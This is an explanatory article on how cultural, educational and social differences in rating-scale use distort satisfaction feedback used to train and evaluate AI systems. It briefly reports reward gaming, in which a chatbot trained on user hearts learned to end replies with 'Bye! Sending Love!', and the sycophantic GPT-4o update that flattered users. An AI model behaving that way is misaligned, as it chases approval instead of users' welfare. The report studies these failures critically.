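# Group differences in rating-scale use and satisfaction feedback for AI systems

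## What does a satisfaction rating record, and how do AI developers use it?

A satisfaction rating is a number or category that a person chooses to show how satisfied they are with, for example, an AI system's answer, a service, or their life as a whole. Companies that build AI assistants collect these ratings from paid raters and ordinary users. They use them to train models to give answers that people rate highly, and to decide whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. Both uses assume that a rating means roughly the same thing whoever gives it. But people use rating scales differently, and some of the differences are associated with culture, education and social position.

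A satisfaction rating records the number a person reports, which is distinct from both the satisfaction they feel and their welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them (philosophical theories define this differently). Two people might each give an AI assistant 80 out of 100, though one is delighted with it and almost never rates anything higher, while the other finds it passable and gives 80 to most things that work. Feeling satisfied also doesn't mean the assistant did the person any good, since someone can be delighted with bad medical advice.

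### From feeling to number

A simple model of the last step, from felt satisfaction to reported number, is a straight line:

r = a + b·u + error

Here r is the rating and u is the person's satisfaction on a scale common to everyone. The shifter, a, is how far the person's ratings sit above or below those that others would give for the same satisfaction. The stretcher, b, is how much the rating moves when satisfaction moves by one unit. The model comes from *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a study by economists who work on surveys of happiness and life satisfaction. The paper defines u as the average number the population would report if everyone were in this person's state, so the average shifter is 0 and the average stretcher is 1. A person's shifter and stretcher therefore have meaning only relative to other raters.

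To see how much people vary in their use of rating scales, Benjamin and colleagues asked 3,358 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate things that should look the same to everybody, such as the darkness of a circle. The intercept a is the rating a person would give at u = 0, but hardly anyone is in that state, so the economists measured the shifter at about 60 on their 0–100 scale, the point around which people's ratings fan out. The shifter had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and they estimated that 95% of stretchers lay between 0.4 and 1.6.

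Given those figures, two people who both report 80 can differ in satisfaction by about 20 points. A person with a stretcher of 0.7 and no shift at the centre reports 80 when u is about 89. A person with a stretcher of 1.3 reports 80 when u is about 75, or 69 if that person also has a shifter of 8. None of these values is unusual in the sample.

The error term is also large. Benjamin and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about 7 points for misjudgements of the thing being rated, and about 16 for slips in answering combined with quirks in how a person treats particular questions, so noise affects any single rating more than the shifter does. When a developer averages many thousands of ratings, most of the noise cancels, but a shifter shared by members of a group remains. The average shifter is zero only across the whole population and can be positive for one group and negative for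 another. More data therefore makes a comparison between groups more precise but no less biased.

Differences between groups can come from response style, reference points or adaptation, which affect different parts of the chain. A response style is a habit of using a scale in a particular way whatever the question is about, so it affects a and b. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing or giving high ratings regardless of content, raises a. Extreme responding, the habit of choosing the ends of the scale, raises b.

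A reference point is the standard against which a person judges. Someone with a family doctor and someone with no clinic in reach may get the same health advice from a chatbot but compare it with very different alternatives. Adaptation is a change in feelings, aspirations or standards after living with a condition for some time. Either can change u itself, since the person without a clinic may really be more pleased. Either can also change only what the numbers mean to the person, which is called scale recalibration and belongs with a and b. We can't tell from the rating alone which has happened. The distinction matters because removing a difference in a corrects a distortion, while removing a difference in u discards a real difference in how people feel.

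Even a perfect estimate of u would not establish a person's welfare, because someone who has got used to poor service can be sincerely satisfied with it. Benjamin and colleagues call their adjusted quantity "common-scale" well-being rather than "true" well-being because calling it "true" would be a normative claim that needs further philosophical argument.

### From ratings to a reward model

AI developers gather feedback in several forms. A slider lets the rater pick any point between two labelled ends. A Likert item offers a handful of ordered options, such as 1 to 5. Chat applications usually put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

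AI developers train mainly on pairwise comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they commonly train on rankings and keep ratings mainly as supplementary data. The two formats overlap, however. Many developers collect comparisons on a Likert scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used eight steps to rule out ties, then discarded the strength of preference and trained only on which answer was preferred. Developers also convert ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, for example, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

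*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) argues that people find comparing answers easier than rating them, and that comparisons contain less bias, inconsistency and subjectivity because the second answer gives the rater something fixed to judge against. A rater who sees only one answer has to set a standard and apply it consistently across hundreds of items. However, each comparison carries little information.

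Human raters cannot score every answer a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score an answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that happens to share its title with Lambert's book, set out the standard recipe. It rests on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

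R₁ and R₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and e is the base of natural logarithms. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it assigns to the choices people made. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version, since it may otherwise learn to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

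The formula uses only the difference R₁ − R₂. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal differences in reward but never its absolute level. The shifter a cancels in a similar way when one person rates two answers and a developer subtracts one rating from the other, which leaves b·(u₁ − u₂) plus error. This is an advantage when groups differ in how generously they rate.

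Comparisons, however, do not record how good either answer is. A group that finds both answers poor and picks the less poor one produces the same data as a group choosing between two excellent answers. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A developer who has only comparisons cannot tell that a model consistently serves some users badly.

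### Hearts and thumbs

A reaction in a chat application rates a single answer, so the user's shifter, a, doesn't cancel out as it does when the same user compares two answers. One can think of the reaction as a rating with a cut-off. The user taps the thumb or the heart when a + b·u + error passes some level, and otherwise does nothing. People with high shifters pass that level more often, and some people never tap anything.

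*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model using hearts from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who could leave one by holding a finger on a response. About 0.1% of messages got a heart. The researchers built a set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive one. Every response without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just doesn't leave hearts. The researchers then trained a version of Llama on this reward together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

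In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also lowered helpfulness scores more, and the most visible change was a bubblier tone. When training optimized too hard for hearts, the model began ending with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which earned hearts without otherwise helping users.

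Han and colleagues acknowledge that hearts are a proxy for satisfaction. Their reward model predicted changes in hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot, but this doesn't show that hearts measure satisfaction. For that link they rely on retention. A 10-point rise in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. People return to products for many reasons, so this is fairly weak evidence that hearts track satisfaction and weaker evidence about welfare. Hearts are also concentrated in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users rarely give them to a refusal, even when refusing was right.

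The best-known failure of this kind of signal happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to shape its models, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in this update. On 2 May, it reported in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

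OpenAI relied on user approval again when it tested the update. Before a launch, the company gives the new model to a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Those users liked the update, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it because of the user signals, a decision it later called wrong. It began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. The test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied on much the same kind of signal that had helped to shape the model.

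If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, users pressed thumbs-up because they liked what they read, but their satisfaction was a poor measure of their welfare. Differences in scale use therefore do not seem to have caused the problem, and correcting for shifters or stretchers would not have fixed it. Such differences would be an additional problem, and they could well exist in the data, since by OpenAI's count 500 million people across every culture used the product each week. Neither of the company's accounts breaks down the thumbs ratings by user group.

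### Rating an answer and rating a life

Heart and thumb ratings apply to a single answer. Researchers have also begun to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives after using an AI system for a while, so far mostly to evaluate a product. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 4.96 to 5.46 in four weeks.

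It is hard to attribute that half point to the chatbot because the study had no control group, people often seek support at a low moment and recover somewhat anyway, and the sample contains only users who were still answering questionnaires in week four. Three of the four authors also list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, which develops Ash. The design handles differences in scale use better than a comparison between different people would, because a stable shifter affects both of a person's ratings and cancels out. A shifter that changes during the four weeks would still look like a change in satisfaction. Van Swearingen and colleagues also write that purpose-built mental health tools learn from rewards for health improvement, alongside or instead of user satisfaction, so developers can use broader outcomes like these in training as well as evaluation.

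Results from other systems suggest the opposite. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Its well-being score averages six questions, one on life satisfaction and the others on positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being.

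Answers about the moment and answers about a longer period can also differ within one experiment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user, and tracked the participants for a month. The relationship-seeking version improved mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the other, but this effect faded with repetition, and psychosocial health did not improve. A developer who trained on mood right after each chat would have picked the relationship-seeking version without improving users' psychosocial health.

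### The PRISM dataset

Most developers don't publish their rating data, which makes it hard for outsiders to study how different groups rate AI systems. A major exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which was built to show how people from different backgrounds judge language models. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific in November and December 2023. The participants include UK and US samples matched to each country's census on age, sex and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies so that no single country would dominate its region's sample.

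Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their values and what they want from an AI system. They then held up to six conversations with models: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial where they live. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number, so that people would not anchor on it or try to match their earlier scores. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The dataset contains 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the participant's profile.

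Kirk and colleagues had three reasons for choosing a slider over a simple choice of the best answer. A slider invites subjective judgement, which was the point of the project. Researchers can convert its scores into a ranking but can't recover scores from a ranking. The scores also record how strongly a person prefers one answer to another. Liu and colleagues use an item from PRISM as their running example, in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the participant preferred the second. Converting the scores to a pair keeps only which answer the participant preferred, so scores of 90 and 10 would yield the same pair as scores of 52 and 50.

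The sample limits comparisons between cultures. It leans white, Western and educated, and 99% of the text is in English. Regional labels can also mislead, because 94% of the participants in the Middle East group come from Israel. The researchers also could not rule out that some people gave a bad model the top score because an offensive model is more fun to argue with.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, and they cite the view from economics that it is foolish to rely heavily on numerical ratings for such comparisons. They write that making participants rank the answers "may have been a smarter design choice", as might collecting both scores and rankings. They also mention asking how much money people would pay for an answer. That would put everyone on one scale, but not a neutral one, because ten pounds means more to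 a poor rater than to a rich one.

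## How differently do groups use the same rating scale?

Survey researchers have compared groups' use of rating scales for decades, mostly by looking for habits that appear in a person's answers to many unrelated questions. The three habits that matter most for satisfaction ratings are acquiescence, extreme responding and midpoint responding (choosing the middle of the scale). Some researchers also include disacquiescence, the habit of disagreeing.

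### Scoring a response style

To separate acquiescence from real approval, a researcher needs both positive and negative statements. Suppose four people judge the same AI answer by rating two positive and two negative statements about it on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 5 ("completely agree").

| Rater | Useful | Waste of time | Clear | Confusing | Average agreement | Answers of 1 or 5 | Answers of 3 | Satisfaction score |
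|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The satisfaction score is the average of all four ratings after the negative statements are reversed, so that a 2 becomes a 4. Rater B agrees with everything more than A does but gets the same score, because the extra agreement raises the positive items and lowers the reversed ones. A balanced questionnaire therefore cancels acquiescence, but not extreme responding. C gets a 5 but may feel no better about the answer than A does, and D may be neutral or may just dislike committing to a view. With only the two positive statements, B and C would look equally delighted. Most product feedback consists of a single positive question or a thumbs up or down, so it has no reversed items to cancel acquiescence.

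In the straight-line model of ratings, extreme responding raises the stretcher and midpoint responding lowers it. When most people like what they are rating, a high stretcher is easy to mistake for a high shifter, because extreme responding then raises ratings as generosity would. Suppose two people have no shifter, and ratings fan out around 60 on the 0–100 scale. If both have a satisfaction of 80, the first, with a stretcher of 1.3, reports 86, and the second, with a stretcher of 0.7, reports 74. If both have a satisfaction of 40, the first reports 34 and the second reports 46.

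### Differences between countries

*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2022) summarizes a mail survey of 26 countries that Anne-Wil Harzing published in 2006. Respondents in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than those in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the middle of the scale and rarely the ends, while those in India and Malaysia showed the opposite pattern on nearly every measure. Of all 26 countries, respondents in Japan were the least likely to agree and the most likely to choose the midpoint. Malaysians of Chinese descent generally fell between Malays and respondents in China, so nationality alone does not explain the differences.

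Harzing and 26 collaborators later tested whether a different answer format would reduce these response styles. A seven-point scale produced less midpoint and extreme responding than a five-point scale but did very little to reduce national differences in agreeing and disagreeing. Asking people to rank the options removed all of these styles. Answers also differed less between countries when people responded in English rather than their own language, so an English-only dataset may hide some national differences.

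*Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* (Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, 2016) is a better source for the size of the differences. It used answers from 7,122 adults in 55 cultural groups across 33 nations, who rated 19 statements on a six-point agreement scale. Ten statements were worded in one direction and nine in the other. Each person's average answer before reverse-scoring measured acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the statement, and their number of 1s and 6s measured extreme responding. About a quarter of the variation in each style was between cultural groups, and the rest was between people in the same group.

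Average agreement ranged from 3.42 in samples from Norway, Hungary and Georgia to 4.03 among Muslims in the Philippines, a gap of 12 points when converted to a 0–100 scale. The typical group was about 3 points from the overall average. Extreme responding varied far more, from 1.7 of the 19 items among urban Peruvians to 8.5 among the Damara of Namibia. These are convenience samples, many of around 100 people recruited through the researchers' networks, so the highest and lowest figures probably exaggerate the true range.

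The same participants also read 21 short portraits of people with different values and rated how similar each person was to themselves. Acquiescence in one format had little relation to acquiescence in the other, with a correlation of about zero across individuals and 0.11 across cultural groups. Extreme responding was much more consistent between formats, with correlations of 0.53 across individuals and 0.83 across groups.

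The cultural traits associated with acquiescence also changed with the format. On the agreement scale, acquiescence was higher in cultures whose members tend to see themselves as similar to others, value harmony and accept influence. A group one standard deviation higher on seeing oneself as different scored 0.58 standard deviations lower on acquiescence. With the portraits, this relationship disappeared, and acquiescence was instead higher in cultures that value a consistent self. Smith and colleagues conclude that replacing agreement scales changes who acquiesces but does not eliminate acquiescence. Answers to the portraits also leaned towards "like me", and acquiescence and extreme responding rose together in that format, as one would expect when a tendency to choose extreme answers is mistaken for a tendency to agree.

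Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style vary with question format. In Smith and colleagues' data, for example, respondents in Malaysia chose the ends of the agreement scale less often than either Chinese sample, but the ends of the portrait scale more often. A correction that a developer estimates on one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

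Evidence from consumer ratings is thinner. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha, et al., 2025), a paper on evaluating language models across cultures, cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred midpoint satisfaction scores while Americans readily gave high ones. It also cites differences between Europe and Asia in online product ratings, and between the Middle East and English-speaking countries in hotel and restaurant reviews, but doesn't give their size or direction. Scale use is hard to isolate in reviews because guests from different countries stay in different hotels, receive different treatment, and decide for themselves whether to post a review.

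### Education, income and trust

*Who's a yea-sayer?* (Posten and Steinmetz, 2022) reports from earlier studies that older, less educated and deferential people may acquiesce more. *Response styles and personality traits* (2014) similarly found that a general tendency to amplify answers rather than moderate them rose with age and fell with education. This tendency was also weaker in more developed countries.

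Income is harder to separate from education, age and place. Smith and colleagues sampled Belgians of high and low socioeconomic status separately. The two groups' average agreement differed by 0.05 on the six-point scale, which could easily be chance. The low-status group chose the ends of the scale more often, on an average of 7.4 items, compared with 6.1 for the high-status group. It was also 15 years younger on average, although age had no consistent relationship with extreme responding in the study as a whole. Rural samples agreed more than urban ones in five of the six countries that had both, with the largest gap in Spain (0.25, or 5 points out of 100). These results fit a modest tendency for people in lower social positions to agree more and choose the ends more often, but they don't show the effect of income alone.

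Posten and Steinmetz studied habitual trust, the general tendency to trust other people. Using World Values Survey data from 76,523 people in 51 countries, they averaged each person's answers to 144 positively worded questions on varied subjects. Trust had a correlation of 0.25 with this average, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation. The relationship held between people in the same country, but a country's average level of trust did not predict its average level of agreement. Trust may therefore help explain differences in ratings within a country, but not between countries.

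### Courtesy towards the asker

People may also adjust their answers to suit the person asking. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured this with 450 men in Bangalore, of whom 250 were auto-rickshaw drivers and 200 were students at an elite science institute. An interviewer showed each man a short music video on two identical phones, said that one phone used her new video player, and asked which looked better, if either. The interviewer was either a local woman who spoke Kannada or a white foreigner, for whom the local woman interpreted when she interviewed drivers.

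In the first experiment the two videos were identical, but 103 men preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other, and 56 saw no difference. The preference was strongest among drivers questioned by the foreigner, at 35 to 7. Drivers questioned by the local woman favoured her video by 19 to 9, and 22 of the 50 saw no difference. Students favoured the interviewer's video by 25 to 11 when the foreigner questioned them and by 24 to 14 when the local woman did. The overall preference is far too large to be chance, but the differences between these conditions are not statistically significant.

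In the second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When neither interviewer claimed a video as hers, drivers preferred the better one by 38 to 4. When the foreign interviewer claimed the worse video, 27 drivers preferred it and 19 preferred the better one. When the local interviewer claimed it, 18 preferred it and 29 preferred the better one. The difference between interviewers is barely significant (p = 0.049). A team that sent only the foreign interviewer could have concluded that drivers liked the worse product. Students were influenced less, but 10 out of 50 still chose the worse video when the foreign interviewer claimed it, compared with 1 out of 50 when nobody did.

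Politeness may not be the whole explanation. Many men gave detailed reasons for preferring one of two identical videos, and Dell and colleagues think the men sincerely believed those reasons. If so, the interviewer's claim changed what the men perceived as well as what they reported. The design also can't separate the effect of the foreigner's higher status from the effect of having a translator present as a second listener.

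When one person rates two answers, comparing the ratings cancels out any general tendency to rate high or low. It doesn't cancel out courtesy, which raises only the rating of the answer that the rater connects with whoever is asking. A rater who guesses which answer comes from a company's new model could favour it in the same way.

No direct replication of the Bangalore experiment appears to exist, and work in other settings has found much weaker effects. According to a World Bank blog post, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) ran five online survey experiments in the United States and found that telling some participants what the researchers expected did not change the results. Offering participants money to confirm the hypothesis changed the results in only a couple of samples. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt (2018) hinted at the desired answer in 11 standard tasks and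 estimated bounds on the effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

These findings are compatible because an anonymous web form differs from a roadside conversation with a foreign researcher. Most AI feedback comes through a screen and is probably closer to the online experiments. The risk of bias is greater in face-to-face testing and perhaps among paid raters who depend on the developer's approval. The direction of the bias can also vary. Dell and colleagues cite health workers in Indonesia who struggled to get patients to criticize, but also work in rural Kenya, where respondents were suspicious of outside interviewers.

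### Habit or attitude?

Much of this literature measures response style with questions about real topics, which makes it easy to mistake a real attitude for a habit. *Response Scales Across Countries* (2021), by ADP, a payroll company that surveys employees around the world, classed people as acquiescent if they chose only the top two answers to questions about engagement at work. Mexico had the most such people, and ADP warned that without a correction it would always appear the happiest country. But a Mexican worker who really is engaged gives the same answers as one who agrees with everything, so a correction based on this measure would lower both workers' scores.

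The World Values Survey result has a similar weakness. One of the 144 questions is about how happy people are, and trusting people may well be happier. Posten and Steinmetz acknowledge that they cannot tell from the survey data whether trust is linked to a general tendency to agree or to the content of the questions. They therefore ran further studies using tasks with less content of this kind, and found that trusting people were also more likely to stay with a default option.

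Researchers can reduce the problem by using opposed statements, as in the table above, or by checking whether a style recurs in unrelated surveys. Smith and colleagues report that national acquiescence scores from different surveys correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7 in earlier work, even though the questions and samples differed. This is good evidence of something stable, although general cheerfulness about life would also carry over from survey to survey. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) looked for styles in answers to factual questions, where opinions would interfere less, using 152,514 respondents in 22 countries.

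Translation can also make groups appear to differ culturally. Villar (2009), in *Agreement answer scale design for multilingual surveys*, found that the wording of the end labels, especially whether "agree" has an intensifier, affects extreme responding but not acquiescence. Two groups with the same response habits could therefore give different ratings because their labels are worded differently.

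*Response styles and personality traits* argues that a response style can be meaningful, because some cultures encourage people to amplify their responses and others to moderate them. If people in a culture that encourages amplification also feel things more strongly, part of the wider spread in their ratings reflects their satisfaction, and a correction should not remove that part.

### The case for comparable scales

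In *The Comparability of Subjective Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant says the worry about comparability is probably overdone. As in conversation, people who answer a survey want to be understood, but "7 out of 10" has no official definition, so they must guess how others will read it. They look for a focal point, the choice that people settle on when they cannot confer. Plant proposes that people take the ends of the scale as the realistic limits of what is being rated, so that 10 on a happiness scale means about as happy as anyone gets, and treat the steps between as equal. If everyone does this, their numbers are comparable without any coordination.

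Plant sets four conditions for ratings to be fully comparable. The feeling must come in amounts. Each step on the scale must stand for the same change in feeling. Each person must use the scale the same way over time, and different people must use it the same way. The last three conditions can hold approximately, and small failures do little harm. Plant finds some evidence for each condition and no strong evidence against any of them, so he tentatively recommends taking ratings at face value until better evidence appears.

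The argument explains why ratings aren't arbitrary, and it fits the modest size of most group differences in agreement. It works less well across cultures, because focal points depend on shared conventions. If people in one country reserve the top mark for perfection and people in another give it to anything satisfactory, raters can be understood within their own country but misread in the other. The argument also depends on raters mainly wanting to be understood, and some of the drivers in Bangalore may have had other aims.

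A reader of Plant's post raised a separate objection: everybody might agree that 5 is happier than 4 even though the step from 4 to 5 differs in size from the step from 1 to 2. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, tested this on 1,268 adults in the UK. They summarize any departure from equal steps in one number:

C = √(variance of the step sizes / largest possible variance)

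C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when the whole scale collapses into a single jump. Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated it in four ways:

- They told a random half of the sample to treat the life satisfaction scale as linear and compared the two halves' answers, which gave a C of 0.105.
- They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10 and later asked for their actual height (0.111).
- They did the same with weight (0.151).
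- They had people draw their own use of the scale with sliders (0.105), and 42% drew a straight line.

These departures are mild but not trivial. On a scale from 0 to 10, C is 0.1 if each step in the lower half covers 1.3 units of satisfaction and each step in the upper half covers 0.7. The four methods also gave conflicting results about which steps were larger. When Kaiser and Lepinteur applied departures of this size to published research on well-being, they could reverse the direction of about 20% of results. Comparisons of the sizes of two effects were much less robust.

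So the straight-line model is a fair approximation of how British adults use a scale on average. That supports Plant's second condition but is little evidence for or against the fourth, because people can all use equal steps and still differ in their shifters and stretchers. Benjamin and colleagues found wide variation in both among American online workers.

### Which group differences hold up?

Japan is the clearest case. Harzing found that respondents there agreed with statements least and chose the midpoint most. In *Lost in translation?*, Courtright and Pashupati report that Japanese respondents gave the fewest extreme answers and the most midpoint answers in a commercial survey of 20,000 people in ten countries. The two Japanese samples in Smith and colleagues' study used the ends of the portrait scale less than any of the other 53 groups. For a product that people like, Japanese ratings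 will therefore tend to understate satisfaction relative to American ones.

In Latin America, the evidence is stronger for extreme responding than for acquiescence. Courtright and Pashupati found the most extreme responding in Brazil and Mexico. All three Brazilian samples in Smith and colleagues' data used the ends of the scale more than average, but with opposed statements they agreed slightly less than average. The Italian samples agreed less than the German ones, which also goes against Harzing's contrast between north and south. Latin American ratings of a well-liked product are still likely to run high, but ratings of a disliked one could run low, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for this.

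In Smith and colleagues' data, samples from the Philippines, Peru, Cameroon, Ghana, Malaysia and Uganda showed the highest agreement. This fits earlier work they cite that links acquiescence to lower national income. However, the three African samples answered in English, and the Ugandan sample's agreement was well below average on the portraits.

Within countries, the best-supported difference is that people with less education agree more. The effect of income on its own is uncertain. Evidence that people defer to the asker is strong only for face-to-face interviews where the asker has higher status.

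## How do expectations and adaptation to hardship change what people report?

People with less education may also give higher ratings because they judge by a lower standard. Unlike acquiescence, which raises answers to almost any question, a low standard raises ratings only of the things it applies to. A person's standard may come from the people around them, past experience of a service, or years of living with a hardship.

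### Comparison with the people nearby

People rate themselves against those around them, so ratings from groups with different norms are hard to compare. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* and illustrate it with height. If men average 5'8" in one country and 6'0" in another, a man of 5'9" in the shorter country will probably feel tall, while a man of 5'11" in the taller country will feel short.

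The more weight people give to the local norm, the more this distorts a comparison of averages. Suppose each person reports q − w·m, where q is what they have, m is their group's average, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The group's average report is then (1 − w)·m. If w is 0, ratings show the full gap between two groups. If w is 0.5, they show half the gap, and if w is 1, they show none of it. Heine and colleagues expect a partial distortion, because people also judge themselves by introspection that depends little on comparison.

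They tested the effect by changing whom people compared themselves with. The participants were 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Participants rated statements about how independent they were and how closely tied to other people ("interdependent"). Academics who specialize in Japan had already agreed which statements fit North Americans better and which fit Japanese people better. Each participant answered three times: with no comparison mentioned, compared with most Japanese people, and compared with most North Americans.

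When no comparison was mentioned, the two groups' answers only weakly matched the specialists' view. When participants compared themselves with people from the other country, the Canadians scored clearly higher on independence and the Japanese clearly higher on interdependence. When they compared themselves with their own compatriots, the Canadians scored higher on interdependence.

Heine and colleagues recognize that asking people to compare themselves with Japanese people may bring out stereotypes, so they also compared students within one country, who presumably share a standard of comparison. In Canada, students of European descent scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than students of Asian descent, as expected. But Canadian students as a whole scored higher than Japanese students on both measures. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*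 (2008) reports a similar mismatch for conscientiousness. Behaviour expected to go with the trait was related to countries' reputations for conscientiousness but not to people's ratings of themselves.

Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute the idea that people rate themselves only against those around them. If people judged their social status that way, average ratings would be about the same in rich and poor countries. But in three large international datasets, people in richer countries consistently rated their status higher. Kusano and Jami conclude that most people take a label such as "middle class" to mean the same thing everywhere.

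This rules out a weight of 1 for social status but not a weight of 0.5, because halving every country's distance from the average leaves the correlation with national wealth unchanged. The weight probably also varies with the subject. People see a lot of how the rich live, but may have little idea what good medical advice looks like elsewhere. The comparison group can also be very small. Gugushvili cites research in which people in rural China compared themselves only with others in their village, and this comparison mattered for their happiness.

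### Expecting poor service

Health researchers often describe satisfaction with a service as the result of comparing it with what the person expected. A high rating can therefore come from good service or low expectations.

Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues (2019), in *Expectations of healthcare quality*, tried to measure expectations directly. They asked 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries to rate a description of a clinic visit for high blood pressure. The nurse is courteous and changes the patient's medicine, but doesn't measure his blood pressure or ask about his symptoms. Even so, 53% rated the care good, very good or excellent. The odds of giving one of these ratings were 2.2 times as high for people with no schooling as for university graduates, and about 1.5 times as high for people who had experienced discrimination from health staff as for those who had not.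 The discrimination result is consistent with the idea that bad treatment lowers people's expectations.

Response style may explain some of these high ratings. People who called their own health excellent had 5.2 times the odds of rating the poor care highly compared with those who called their health poor, and they used the same five labels for both answers. Healthy people may be less bothered by a careless nurse, but a habit of ticking "excellent" would produce the same result. Roder-DeWan and colleagues left out a description of good care to keep the survey short, so they could not check whether the same people would rate everything highly.

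*Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries* (Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues, 2026) included such a description in surveys of nationally representative samples and analysed responses from 18,312 people who had used health care in the past year. Only 16% rated the poor care as fair or better, and about 8% rated it good or better. Lewis and colleagues attribute the lower figure to differently written descriptions and more representative samples, so the 53% shouldn't be taken as typical. The share rating poor care as fair or better ranged from 6% in the UK to 41% in South Korea and had little relation to national health spending, so low expectations aren't limited to poor countries.

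Within countries, the second description helps to separate low expectations from generous scoring. The odds of accepting the poor care were about a third lower for people with post-secondary education than for people with no schooling, and about a third lower for the highest earners than for the lowest. Neither education nor income clearly predicted ratings of the adequate care, which less educated and poorer people should also have rated more highly if they were simply generous raters. The difference therefore seems to lie in how people judge bad care. By contrast, people who called their own health excellent rated both descriptions more favourably, which looks more like a general habit of generous scoring.

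### Four reasons for an 8

A person may live with poor conditions for decades, long enough for both their feelings and their standards to change. Suppose a poor woman in a village with no clinic rates her life 8 out of 10. Her rating has at least four possible explanations, and different evidence would support each one.

| Explanation | What has happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
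| Adaptation | She has got used to her conditions and feels well | Good mood when researchers ask about it throughout the day |
| Scale recalibration | She feels worse than the number suggests, but now gives an 8 to a life that she would once have called a 6 | She remembers an earlier, better period as well above the rating she gave it then |
| Comparison | She judges her life against neighbours who have less | Her rating falls when an interviewer asks her to compare herself with people in the city |
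| Lost desire | She has stopped wanting a clinic because she can't have one | She says she doesn't want one, but changes her mind once one opens |

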